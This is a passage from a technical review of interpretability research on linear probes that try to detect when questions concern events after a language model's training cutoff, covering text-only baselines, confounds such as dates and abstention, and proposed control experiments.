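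At the last token of the prompt, the probe on the best layer had an AUROC of 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.92 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.89 for Gemma 4 31B. Question length alone reached at most 0.58, and article popularity at most 0.60. Aijaz and colleagues report that a probe on the vector before the first layer scored about 0.5. This helps check that the vectors were recorded correctly, but it can't rule out cues in the wording, because the vector at that stage contains nothing from the question. The probes' scores on the best layers may also be higher than a working system would achieve, since the comparison left out facts that the models sometimes got right.

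Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, tested names instead of facts. They used the Pythia models, whose training text, the Pile, is public, so they could check what the models were trained on. They replaced the names of real people, companies and products with invented ones of a similar style, then looked up a sample of both in the Pile. The median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the type of question, and the median invented name appeared at most twice.

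A linear probe on the last token of the name distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.90 in models with more than two billion parameters. The probe worked best on layers just before the middle of the network. Since another language model had invented the names, the probe may partly have been detecting that model's style. The two Pythia models whose answers the researchers examined still tended to give a specific place or company for an invented name, even though a vaguer answer could have been true.

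If familiar names suppress this signal, as they seem to suppress refusals, probes like these will work less well on new events in famous people's lives than on questions about newcomers. To test this, one could train a probe on known and unknown facts from well before the cutoff, then apply it without retraining to post-cutoff questions about famous people. A separate cutoff direction might be unnecessary if the probe scored those questions like unknown facts. If it scored them like known facts, the matched questions would be needed to find out whether the model represents the cutoff.

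## What a cutoff probe may be reading instead

Activations depend on the wording of the question as well as on what the model has learned. Suppose every post-cutoff question in a test names the year 2025 and no pre-cutoff question does. A probe could separate the two sets perfectly just by detecting "2025", as a text search could. Its perfect score would not show that the activations contain any sign of missing knowledge.

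To check whether a cutoff probe is only picking up the question's wording, researchers train a second classifier, called a prompt-feature baseline, on the same labels using only the question's text. If the probe is no more accurate than the baseline, there is no evidence that the model's activations add information beyond the wording. The probe may also be detecting something about the model other than its cutoff, such as how difficult the question is for the model or whether it is about to abstain.

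### Years, vocabulary and sources

Researchers ran into this problem on a large scale in work on membership inference, which tries to determine whether a model was trained on a particular text. Developers rarely publish their training data, so many studies treated texts from before a model's cutoff as probable training texts and later ones as texts the model could not have seen. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate such sets with a classifier that only counted words, without using a language model. On WikiMIA, a popular set of Wikipedia passages about events, the classifier's AUROC was 0.99. The most useful words were years, such as 2014 and 2023. The method originally proposed by WikiMIA's creators, which used a language model, had scored 0.74.

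*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) describes a simple method that treats a text as training data if every date in it falls before a chosen threshold. On a set of research papers from before and after a cutoff, counting words gave an AUROC of 0.753, slightly above 0.745, the best published result for a method that used the model.

Removing the years makes the two sets harder to tell apart, but other differences remain. Meeus and colleagues also tested paper abstracts, which rarely contain dates, and the word counter still scored 0.60. Words such as "github" and "training" had become more common as research topics changed. On a random split of a single collection, the word counter scored between 0.48 and 0.55, close to chance.

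These differences can grow with time. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that an attack's AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.80 when the unseen papers came from June 2023 instead of August 2020. The researchers suspected that new topics, new terminology, dates and references caused the rise. A cutoff probe trained on events from long before and long after the cutoff would have the same cues available.

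A cutoff probe may also be detecting which source a question came from. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes to distinguish three kinds of reasoning in Qwen3-14B, using a different benchmark for each kind. The probes were 100% accurate, but accuracy fell to chance after the researchers statistically removed the effects of source, number of answer options and response length.

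That drop was almost inevitable. Each benchmark supplied only one kind of reasoning, so removing everything that predicts the benchmark also removes everything that predicts the kind of reasoning. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model represents the difference between the kinds of reasoning. A cutoff probe would have the same problem if all the post-cutoff questions came from one source and all the pre-cutoff questions came from another. A statistical correction could not fix this afterwards, so both sets need to include questions from the same sources.

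### Difficulty

Post-cutoff questions are usually harder for the model, so a probe might detect signs of difficulty that have nothing to do with dates. Some of these signs are visible in the question. For example, if a model is good at science and bad at history, the subject alone helps predict whether it will answer correctly.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) measured how well such cues predict whether a model will answer correctly. It used a separate text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, which turns a question into a vector but has little factual knowledge. A classifier used only these vectors to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six sets of questions.

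The highest score was on a set called ParaRel, in which Llama got nearly all the questions on some subjects right and nearly all on others wrong. The researchers then put different subjects in the training and test sets:

| ParaRel | Text encoder | Probe on Llama's activations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subjects in training and testing | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Different subjects | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 |

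Both scores fell, but the probe's advantage doubled. Seo and colleagues treat this difference as the model's own contribution:

$$\text{model's contribution}\approx \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{activations}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{text}}.$$

Subtracting the text-only score from the probe's score gives only a rough estimate, because when the wording and the model's knowledge both show that a question is hard, the subtraction counts the overlap as coming from the wording alone. Still, a good test should make the text-only score as low as possible, even if the probe's score falls too.

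### How ConfabQA separates date from difficulty

Vladimir Kazei built a question set called ConfabQA to separate some of these explanations, and described it in November 2026 in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. Its 784 questions cover science, history, culture and cinema. They are the questions discussed in an earlier section, on which Qwen3-1.7B was about as confident about events after its cutoff as about events before it.

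Kazei included 153 obscure questions about older facts that were probably in the training text, so that the "before the cutoff" group would not consist only of questions the model answered correctly. One question was who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer is Rod Steiger, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently named someone else.

Kazei recorded activations at the last token of the prompt and trained a linear probe on each layer, as the previous section described. The same questions also went to four classifiers that had no access to the activations:

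- One used the words and two-word phrases in the question, giving more weight to rarer ones.
- Another used simple measurements, including the question's length, the number of capitalized words, whether it named a year, and which year.
- A third used these measurements and the subject area.
- The last also used the category that Kazei had given the question: well-known, obscure or post-cutoff.

The fourth classifier can't serve as a baseline for the cutoff probe, because its input contains the correct label. In every other case, Kazei subtracted the accuracy of the best text-only classifier from that of the best probe:

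$$h_{\text{adds}}=\max_{\text{layers}}(\text{probe accuracy})-\max_{\text{baselines}}(\text{text-only accuracy}).$$

These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Task | Questions | Always choosing the commoner label | Best text-only classifier | Best probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-cutoff or post-cutoff | 784 | 62.2% | 95.2% | 98.2% | +3.0 points |
| Correct or not | 784 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
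| Correct or not, pre-cutoff only | 296 | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, obscure only | 153 | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Abstained or wrong | 549 | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Abstained or wrong, post-cutoff only | 393 | 62.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |

### What the cutoff probe detected

A classifier using only simple measurements of the text reached 95.2% accuracy, mainly because nearly every post-cutoff question names a year. The cutoff probe reached 98.2%, and always answering "post-cutoff" would score 62.2%. Of the 784 questions, the text-only classifier misclassified about 38 and the probe about 14, so the activations helped with about 24. Kazei treats the cutoff result as a check that the questions contained a clear date cue, not as evidence that the model represents its own cutoff.

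Part of the three-point advantage could also be due to weak text-only classifiers. They can count capital letters and match words from other questions, but they can't use the fact that *Mickey 17* is a recent film. A better text classifier might close the gap.

The probe's labels followed the period of the question, whether or not the model could answer it. Qwen3-1.7B got 156 pre-cutoff questions wrong, and because the probe made only 14 errors in total, it must have labeled at least 142 of those questions pre-cutoff. The model also got 95 post-cutoff questions right, and the probe labeled at least 81 of those post-cutoff. A system that relied on this probe to catch wrong answers would miss nearly all the wrong answers to pre-cutoff questions.

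The probe's accuracy was already close to its maximum at layer 10 of 28 and peaked at layer 13. This early rise is consistent with the probe using a cue in the wording, such as a year, which the model can process without looking up a fact. It is weak evidence, though, because a model might also recognize in its early layers that a name is unfamiliar.

Elbadry and colleagues' probes for facts that changed after the cutoff give some support to this interpretation. When the researchers kept only questions about post-cutoff years, which weakened the year as a clue, the best layer moved from 8 to 22 in Qwen 2.5 and from 10 to 28 in the larger Gemma 2 model. But it stayed at layer 6 in Mistral and moved slightly earlier in Llama 2. Several layers performed almost equally well, so the exact layer numbers mean little.

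### A coming abstention

Detecting that the model is about to abstain can't explain the probe's result for Qwen3-1.7B, even though all 147 of the model's abstentions on ConfabQA were on post-cutoff questions. A perfect detector of abstentions would correctly label those 147 questions and the 296 pre-cutoff ones, but it would miss the other 341 post-cutoff questions. Its accuracy would be 57%, worse than always answering "post-cutoff".

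For Llama 3.2 3B, the same explanation could account for nearly the whole result. The model declined 475 of the 488 post-cutoff questions, and the published figures imply that it also declined about 25 of the 296 pre-cutoff ones. A probe that perfectly detected abstentions would therefore correctly classify about 746 of the 784 questions, or 95%, as pre- or post-cutoff. Llama's cutoff probe reached 99.4%, only about four points higher. It performed best at layer 25, which is late enough for the decision to abstain to be visible in the activations.

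Predicting abstention is useful in itself, and for two models, activations predicted it better than text alone. Kazei excluded correct answers and trained probes to distinguish abstentions from wrong answers. The best probe beat the best text-only classifier by 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B, the margin was 2.2 points, within the variation between test sets. Llama abstained so consistently after the cutoff that the text alone predicted its behavior with 93.6% accuracy.

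For Qwen, the margin grew to 9.6 points when the probe used only post-cutoff questions, so the cutoff label was not causing the margin. The activations just before an answer must contain the information that determines how the answer begins, but the model may have no internal record that a fact it states is wrong.

The labels behind these margins are debatable. Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers, and some that it counted as abstentions were denials. For example, when asked who was US attorney general in February 2025, it replied that there was none. A Google system with web search regraded all the answers and marked 38 of the 147 supposed abstentions as wrong. With the new labels, the probe's margin over the word-based classifier fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points, so roughly half the advantage depended on the grader. The activations still appear to add some information beyond the words.

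### Changing how an answer opens

To test whether the abstention direction affects Qwen's answers, Kazei added it to the model's activations just before the first word of an answer. When the addition was large enough, the model's replies to questions it had previously answered wrongly nearly always began with a phrase typical of its abstentions, such as "As of". Only about a third of these replies ended as abstentions, and the rest went on to give an answer.

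One question was who directed *Emilia Pérez*, and the correct answer is Jacques Audiard. The model originally named Luis Llosa. After the change, it began its reply with "As of 2024" but still gave a wrong name, Miguel Ángel Martínez.

Forcing the model to begin with "As", without changing its activations, produced abstentions about as often as pushing the activations along the direction did. Pushing them the opposite way made the model attempt questions it had declined, and most of the new answers were wrong. Answers that had been correct mostly stayed correct. The direction therefore controls how an answer opens and has little effect on which facts the model can supply.

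The effect also appeared in Gemma 2 2B, but the evidence from Llama was insufficient to establish it. None of these experiments changed the cutoff direction, so they did not test whether a model uses the difference between pre-cutoff and post-cutoff questions when it answers.

### How far to trust ConfabQA

ConfabQA has one author and tests models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The 4-billion-parameter model was tested only on general knowledge questions, in a separate experiment. On such questions, Llama 3.2 3B's activations predicted whether an answer was correct 21 to 25 points better than the text did, compared with 4 to 10 points for Qwen3-1.7B. The small margins for correctness in the ConfabQA table therefore don't apply to every model.

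The reference answers for 400 post-cutoff questions were unverified when Kazei ran the experiments. A later automated check flagged 22 questions with a wrong reference answer or a false premise, 43 ambiguous questions and 63 groups of near-duplicates. A wrong reference answer can change whether the model's answer counts as correct, but not the question's cutoff label.

Date errors matter more for the cutoff probe. According to ConfabQA's records, the answers to 107 of the supposedly post-cutoff questions were already true before the set's stated cutoff of September 2024, although some of these recorded dates are wrong too. Kazei also used the same labels for all three models, so the experiment could not show whether each probe had found its own model's cutoff.

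Many questions came from templates, with up to 100 in a single source file, and Kazei did not keep related questions together when splitting them into training and test sets. This could raise the scores of both the probes and the text-only classifiers. Kazei expects the text-only classifiers to benefit at least as much, but did not repeat the experiment with related questions grouped.

### Removing or contradicting the year

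The simplest improvement would be to remove years from the questions. For example, "Who directed *Mickey 17*?" needs no year, although questions about recurring events usually need one.

Elbadry and colleagues trained a probe for changed facts on the original questions, then tested it on questions with the words about time removed. The probe kept 91% of its margin above chance, so it did not depend entirely on those words. But this probe detected whether a fact had changed, and nobody has shown the same result for a general cutoff probe.

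Another approach is to keep the cues but make them misleading, as *Structured but Silent* (2026) did for probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests worded to mislead, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were 79% accurate on the property being tested, compared with about 62% for text classifiers, including one that used sentence embeddings. A probe can therefore detect more than surface wording.

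A similar test for cutoff probes, so far only a proposal, would use questions whose year suggests the wrong side of the cutoff. Astronomers calculated long ago that a total solar eclipse would cross Spain in August 2026, so a model with data up to 2024 could know the month even though the question names 2026. Conversely, the 1921 census records became public in 2022, so answers first published in them are post-cutoff for a model with data up to 2021, even though the questions name 1921. A classifier that relied on the year would get both kinds of question wrong.

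### Invented events

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* points out that nobody can write questions about real events in the distant future, because the facts don't exist yet. Invented events avoid this problem and let a researcher change the date without changing anything else.

Suppose that someone makes up a town called Varnholt and writes two questions. One asks who led the inquiry into the Varnholt dam failure of March 2016, and the other asks the same about March 2031. The model has never seen either event, and the name is equally unfamiliar in both. The possible results are:

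| What the probe detects | Invented event in 2016 | Invented event in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| The year in the question | Pre-cutoff | Post-cutoff |
| Unfamiliar names or missing knowledge | Post-cutoff | Post-cutoff |
| Only the topic | Same as for 2031 | Same as for 2016 |

This proposal is also untested, and it would not distinguish a model that compares the question's year with its own cutoff from a probe that simply detects late years. A researcher could tell them apart by moving the invented event forward one year at a time to see where the probe's output changes, then repeating the test on a model with a later cutoff to see whether the change comes later too.

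### Comparing models with different cutoffs

The strongest control is to ask two models with different cutoffs the same questions. Wording alone then can't explain why a probe classifies a question as pre-cutoff in one model and post-cutoff in the other.

Elbadry and colleagues' comparison came close to this, but they trained each probe on its own model's labels, and a text-only classifier could have learned those labels too. The same problem affects their finding that average probe scores rose for facts that changed near or after each model's cutoff.

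The solution proposed here is to train both probes on the same questions with the same labels, and to leave the period between the two cutoffs out of training. Suppose Model A's effective cutoff is December 2022 and Model B's is December 2023. A researcher trains both probes on events from 2021, labeled pre-cutoff, and events from 2025, labeled post-cutoff. These labels are correct for both models. The researcher then tests the probes on events from 2022 through 2024. The invented percentages below show the share of questions that each probe classifies as post-cutoff.

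| Events tested | If the probes detect wording: Model A | If the probes detect wording: Model B | If the probes detect missing knowledge: Model A | If the probes detect missing knowledge: Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| 2023 | 50% | 50% | 85% | 10% |
| 2024 | 75% | 75% | 90% | 85% |

Only Model B could have learned about the events of 2023, so those events show what the probes detect. If the probes detect dates and vocabulary, scores rise at the same event date in both models. If they detect missing knowledge, the rise comes a year later in Model B.

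One probe might also give higher scores than the other in every year. To allow for this, the researcher can subtract the average difference in 2022 and 2024 from the difference in 2023. With $A_y$ and $B_y$ for the two models' percentages in year $y$,

$$\text{shift}=(A_{2023}-B_{2023})-\frac{(A_{2022}-B_{2022})+(A_{2024}-B_{2024})}{2}.$$

This gives 75 − (0 + 5)/2 = 72.5 points for the missing-knowledge columns and zero for the wording columns. A real result would probably fall between the two, since a probe can use several cues at once.

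The step may also be gradual. *LLMLagBench* found more than one partial cutoff in some models, and a model learns some events from a given month but not others. The researcher should therefore test whether each model can answer each question. *FutureBench* (2026), a test of how models handle evidence that conflicts with their knowledge, uses event dates to form its two groups but then asks every question without supporting text to see which ones each model can answer. In the comparison above, the most informative questions from 2023 would be those that Model B answers correctly and Model A doesn't.

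### Models that differ only in their cutoff

Two ordinary models differ in much more than their cutoffs, possibly including their size, training and how often they abstain. If Model A declines questions about 2023 and Model B answers them, a difference in where the probe's step falls could reflect that Model A is about to abstain, rather than a difference in cutoff. The researcher could reduce this problem by using only questions that both models attempt, or by testing base models, which haven't been trained to abstain.

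Some research models come in versions that share a design and differ mainly in their training cutoff. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* includes three such families: TiMaGPT, ChronoGPT-Instruct and DatedGPT. ChronoGPT has a version for the end of each year from 1999 to 2024, and DatedGPT has one for each year from 2013 to 2024. No cutoff probe described here has used these families.

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, measured memory in ChronoGPT and DatedGPT by asking whether US economic growth had been above or below 2% in given quarters between 2000 and 2024. The ChronoGPT version trained on text up to 2011 scored an AUROC of 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, although it could not have known any of the outcomes. Its general associations with dates happened to match the economy a little better than chance.

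An AUROC above 0.5 therefore doesn't show that a model remembers something. Arunkumar and colleagues compared seven ordinary models with versions of ChronoGPT that could not have seen the answers, because they were restricted to text from before each outcome. Six of the seven scored higher than the ChronoGPT versions.

The comparison of ChronoGPT and DatedGPT versions was inconclusive. For five versions, the score on outcomes the model could have seen minus the score on outcomes it could not have seen ranged from −0.19 to +0.12, and the margin of error for each difference included zero. Comparisons of neighboring versions on the same outcomes used only 16 to 20 questions each.

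A cutoff probe would need many more than 20 questions. If two models each classify about half of 20 questions as post-cutoff, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. With 500 questions, the margin falls to about six points, assuming the questions are independent. ChronoGPT and DatedGPT are also small, with 1.3 to 1.6 billion parameters, so they may have learned too little about each year's news to produce a clear step at the cutoff.

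Even a clear step that moved with the cutoff could come from unfamiliar names. The events of 2023 brought new people, companies and films into the news, and Model A would not recognize many of them. The researcher could test this by repeating the comparison using only new events in the lives of people who were already famous in 2021. If the step disappeared, the probe had probably been detecting unfamiliar names.

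## Whether activations add to what the model says

A cutoff probe that passes every control in the previous section is still of little use if it flags only questions that the model already declines. On the dated facts in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, GPT-5 almost never claimed knowledge from after its effective cutoff, so even a perfect probe would have had almost nothing to correct. Llama 3.3 70B made such claims more often, so a probe could catch more.

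A probe adds evidence only if it predicts errors that the model's stated confidence misses. Several experiments described here compared probes with stated confidence, but none did so on post-cutoff questions.

### Predicting errors with and without the probe

The test compares two formulas for the chance that an answer is wrong. One uses only the model's stated confidence $c$, and the other also uses the probe score $s$:

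$$P(\text{wrong}\mid c)=\sigma(a+bc),\qquad P(\text{wrong}\mid c,s)=\sigma(a'+b'c+gs).$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, as in logistic regression. The researcher fits the constants on some questions and compares the formulas' Brier scores on others, with $y_i=1$ if answer $i$ is wrong. The probe adds information if including it lowers the score.

Researchers should compare the probe and the formulas on questions about months that were not used to train the probe or fit the formulas. For an effective cutoff of December 2024, a researcher could train the probe on events from 2022 and early 2025, fit the formulas on events from 2023 and late 2025, and compare them on events from 2024 and early 2026. Fitting the formulas on the probe's training questions would make the probe look more reliable than it is, because it separates those questions better than new ones.

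The model also has to answer every question, even when it reports not knowing, because an unanswered question has no error to predict. FinDendro's prompt requires this. In the invented example below, a model answers all 200 questions, and a probe classifies each question as pre-cutoff or post-cutoff.

| Model's claim | Probe's classification | Questions | Wrong answers | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
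| Knows | Pre-cutoff | 90 | 9 (10%) | A fact the model probably learned |
| Knows | Post-cutoff | 50 | 40 (80%) | Overconfidence about an event after the cutoff |
| Does not know | Pre-cutoff | 20 | 10 (50%) | An obscure older fact, or underconfidence |
| Does not know | Post-cutoff | 40 | 36 (90%) | Missing knowledge that the model reports |

Of the 140 answers that the model claims to know, 35% are wrong. The probe divides them into a group of 90 with 10% errors and a group of 50 with 80%. Predicting errors from these rates gives a Brier score of 0.21 with the claims alone and 0.12 with the claims and the probe together. A system that ran a web search for each of the 50 answers in the second group would catch 40 errors. It would need about 114 searches to catch as many if it chose at random among the 140.

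If both groups had contained 35% errors, the probe would have added nothing, even if it had classified every date correctly. The probe also can't help with the nine errors in the top row, which might be false beliefs about old events. The ten flagged answers that were right could be lucky guesses or facts that had not changed since the cutoff.

The probe could produce the same improvement by detecting a year in the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* includes post-cutoff questions and compares its probes with the question's text, but not with stated confidence. A full test would add the text to both formulas, so that any improvement from the probe reflects information found in neither the question's wording nor the model's stated confidence.

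### Predicting a correct answer from the question

In *No Answer Needed* (ICLR 2026), Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations at the end of each question, before it answered, then graded the answer. Their probe was the difference between a model's average activations on questions it got right and on those it got wrong in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions.

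In a separate prompt, they asked each model how confident it was, as a percentage, that it could answer the question. They also trained a classifier on TriviaQA that saw only a text encoder's vector for each question. They then tested all three methods on other datasets, without retraining the probe or the classifier. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Questions | Text classifier | Stated confidence | Probe |
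|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The probes beat stated confidence in 29 of 30 comparisons across the six models and the five datasets other than word problems. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B on simple arithmetic. On word problems, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.60, close to chance. These problems take several steps, so activations from before the first step may contain little sign of a later mistake.

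Stated confidence was sometimes a weak baseline. For Llama 3.1 8B, it had an AUROC of 0.50 on four of the six datasets, no better than chance. The model appears to be the base version, which may not have followed the request to state its confidence.

The text classifier did better on the kind of questions it was trained on. A more flexible version of it beat the probe for all six models on TriviaQA. On questions about people, cities, medals and arithmetic, however, the probe beat the simpler text classifier in 23 of 24 comparisons. Seo and colleagues found a similar pattern on ParaRel, where cues in the wording lost most of their value once the subjects changed.

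The probe's ranking of questions carried over to new datasets better than its threshold did. Ministral 8B's trivia probe had an AUROC of 0.84 on the cities dataset, but with the threshold chosen on trivia, its accuracy there was 50.0%, no better than chance. A probe and threshold trained on cities reached 77.4%. A developer who chooses a threshold using old trivia may therefore find that it flags every question about this month's news, or none.

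Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that a probe trained on 2,560 questions worked as well as one trained on 48,540, and that as few as 160 questions were enough to train a usable probe. This is encouraging for work on cutoffs, because sets of dated questions rarely contain more than a few thousand.

But none of their datasets was designed to include events after the models' cutoffs. The researchers also tested each method separately. Two methods with the same AUROC may miss the same errors or different ones, so these scores can't show how much a probe adds to stated confidence. Some of the probe's success also came from questions where the model had already said "I don't know." The researchers counted that reply as a wrong answer, and questions that got it tended to have the lowest probe scores.

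*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that linear probes beat stated confidence in all three domains it tested. Probes were better calibrated when they used activations from after the model had written its solution, but a system that must decide whether to search before it answers doesn't have those activations yet.

### Other measures of confidence

Stated confidence may be the easiest measure for a probe to beat. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,406 definitions in English and Chinese, asked for the word each one defined, and compared ways of predicting which words a model would fail to produce. The models' stated confidence, a rating from 0 to 100, did no better than chance. A probe did better, but agreement among 20 sampled answers and the probability the model gave to its own answer being correct both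 did better than the probe.

The average failure rate of the other five models on the same word also beat every probe. That rate can't be used as a warning in practice because calculating it requires the right answers, but the result suggests that the probes were mostly detecting words that are hard for any model. Xia and colleagues therefore treat the probe as a practical warning sign, not as evidence that a model has knowledge of its own state.

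A model's repeated answers can agree and still be wrong, as they could if it kept naming Francis as pope. When Xia and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B a definition of "unilateralism", it answered "isolationism" all 21 times. A probe of the model's activations might add the most information in such cases, but the study tested vocabulary, not knowledge of events.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring added value, because it tests whether activations help predict errors once answer length and token probabilities are known. When the researchers also included question difficulty, activations from early in the reasoning added little to comparisons between questions, but they still helped to tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. A cutoff probe that reads only the prompt could not do this, because it gives both answers the same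 score.

### Facts about familiar names

Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a signal about individual facts instead of names. They turned Wikidata facts about footballers, films, cities and songs into unfinished sentences such as "The director of the movie Inception is". A linear probe on Gemma 2 2B, applied at the last token before the answer, distinguished known facts from "forgotten" ones with 82% accuracy, compared with 51% for the baseline. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 79% and 67%, and for the smallest Pythia model the probe did no better than the baseline.

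Tamoyan and colleagues defined "known" loosely. They counted a fact as known if more of the answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most likely predictions than in the least likely 30% of its vocabulary. A name whose tokens ranked 400th would qualify, although the model would hardly ever give it as an answer. The probe therefore separates facts whose answers the model ranks fairly high from facts whose answers it ranks very low, which is easier than separating right answers from wrong ones.

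The dataset is relevant to new events in famous people's lives because 1,865 of its 3,669 names had at least one fact that Gemma 2 2B could recall and at least one that it got wrong. A probe that detected only familiar names would score both kinds of fact the same. The tested probe's accuracy on these mixed names would therefore be a good measure of whether it detects missing facts, but the 82% accuracy covers all the names together. Some of that accuracy could also come from the type of fact if, for example, models recall directors better than release years.

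Adding an unrelated sentence to the prompt lowered the probe's accuracy only to 79%, but adding a few other facts about the same name lowered it to 65%. Tamoyan and colleagues did not compare the probe with the model's stated confidence or test it on post-cutoff data.

### Unanswerable questions that get answers

A 2026 experiment on Llama 3.1 8B found a much larger gap between what a probe could detect and how the model behaved. It used SelfAware, a 2023 set of 3,369 questions, of which 1,031 have no knowable answer because they are hypothetical, contradictory, matters of opinion or about the future. A linear probe at layer 15 distinguished the unanswerable questions from the answerable ones with 97.4% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two groups). The model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

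In the published counts, the model also abstained on 641 of the answerable questions (27%). Its abstentions were therefore useless as a sign that a question had no answer, and almost any working signal would have added information.

It is less clear that the probe detected missing knowledge. The answerable questions came from existing trivia sets and the unanswerable ones from elsewhere, so a classifier that saw only the text might have done nearly as well. Answering a question that has no settled answer isn't necessarily an error, since a model can reasonably discuss the meaning of life without claiming to know it. This might explain the odd result that the unanswerable questions the model answered were, on average, further toward the "unanswerable" end of the probe's axis than those it declined.

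The abstention figures depend on a small model's judgment of each reply. The experimenters checked 15 of these judgments by hand and found them all correct, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 18%. Nobody knew the answers to SelfAware's questions about the future when the questions were written, so they are not post-cutoff questions in the sense used here. The experiment therefore leaves open whether Llama's activations would flag an event that had already happened and that other people knew about.

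### Information that is readable but unused

Some evidence suggests that stated confidence and correctness depend on different things inside a model. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which a model's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether the model would later abstain than of whether it was right. It also describes Miao and Ungar's finding that the direction behind stated confidence was nearly perpendicular to the direction of an accuracy probe.

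Multiple-choice tests show a similar separation. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), a probe trained to pick the right option did so more often than the model. A second probe predicted the model's choice, often with over 90% accuracy. But the researchers trained the first probe on correct answers from each test, so it may have learned something about the test that was not already in the model.

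A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, tested this with questions such as how many days lie between March 15 and June 22. At one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a probe could read the day of the year almost perfectly. The researchers then removed the probe's directions from the activations. For a single direction $w$ of length one, removal means

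$$h'=h-(h\cdot w)\,w,$$

which sets the value along $w$ to zero and leaves the rest of the vector $h$ alone.

The model's accuracy fell by 0.6 points from 42%. The researchers then used distributed alignment search, the method used in the verb-tense experiments described earlier, to find four directions that affected the answer. Removing those directions reduced accuracy to zero, while removing random ones had almost no effect. They found the same contrast in four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

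A probe on an untrained copy of Pythia 1.4B also recovered dates well, explaining 95.6% of their variation, although that model had learned nothing about calendars. The dates were in the prompt, and random weights preserve enough of the input for a probe to recover them.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that a model may still use what a probe reads even if removing the probe's direction leaves the model's answers unchanged. Suppose that a model stores the same value $y$ in two places, so that its activations are $(y,y)$, and that a probe reads the first. Removing the probe's direction leaves $(0,y)$. The old probe now fails, but a newly trained one can read $y$ from the second place. The rest of the model can too, so its answers could stay the same even if they depend on $y$.

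Jiang found such copies in small models trained on formal tasks, such as deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. These models lost at most 5% of their above-chance accuracy on that task when Jiang removed one direction. Jiang then repeatedly removed a direction and trained a new probe, until the probes failed or about 100 directions were gone. A small transformer lost 94% of its above-chance accuracy in this way, compared with 0.1% when Jiang removed the same number of random directions.

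The same objection applies to the 0.6-point loss in Gemma. Fadnavis and colleagues also tried two methods meant to erase a property more thoroughly, again with no effect, but they removed only four of 2,304 dimensions. Training a new probe after the removal would show whether the date was still present in the activations.

The four directions that did matter are also hard to interpret. Features aligned with them at that layer respond to forms of the verb "to be", so removing the directions may have disrupted how the model read the question rather than its arithmetic with dates. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* shows this problem more clearly. The same search method found directions that could change wrong verdicts on sums into right ones, so they seemed to represent whether a sum was true. But on new examples, a probe on those directions identified the model's own prediction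 perfectly and whether the sum was true no better than chance.

If a probe score predicts errors on new months, a system can use it as an alarm even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. Whether the model uses that information matters for the stronger claim that the model "knows" an event is past its cutoff and answers anyway. Supporting that claim would take an experiment in which changing the cutoff signal changes whether the model answers. If removing the signal has no effect, Jiang's check would also be needed.

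Even a probe used as an alarm can fail if the activations change in a way that its training data did not cover. Fadnavis and colleagues deliberately altered activations so that the part driving the answer shifted by 71 days, while the probe's reading was off by less than six days. Ordinary questions are unlikely to change activations this way, but the result is a reason to keep testing a probe after deployment.

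### Acting on agreement and disagreement

When the model's answer is that it doesn't know and the probe classifies the question as post-cutoff, it is sensible to search or abstain. But the two signals are not independent, because both may be responding to the same year or unfamiliar name. In the table of 200 questions, the error rate is 90% when both signals indicate missing knowledge, whereas treating them as independent would give 95%. Fitting the formulas to real answers corrects for this overlap.

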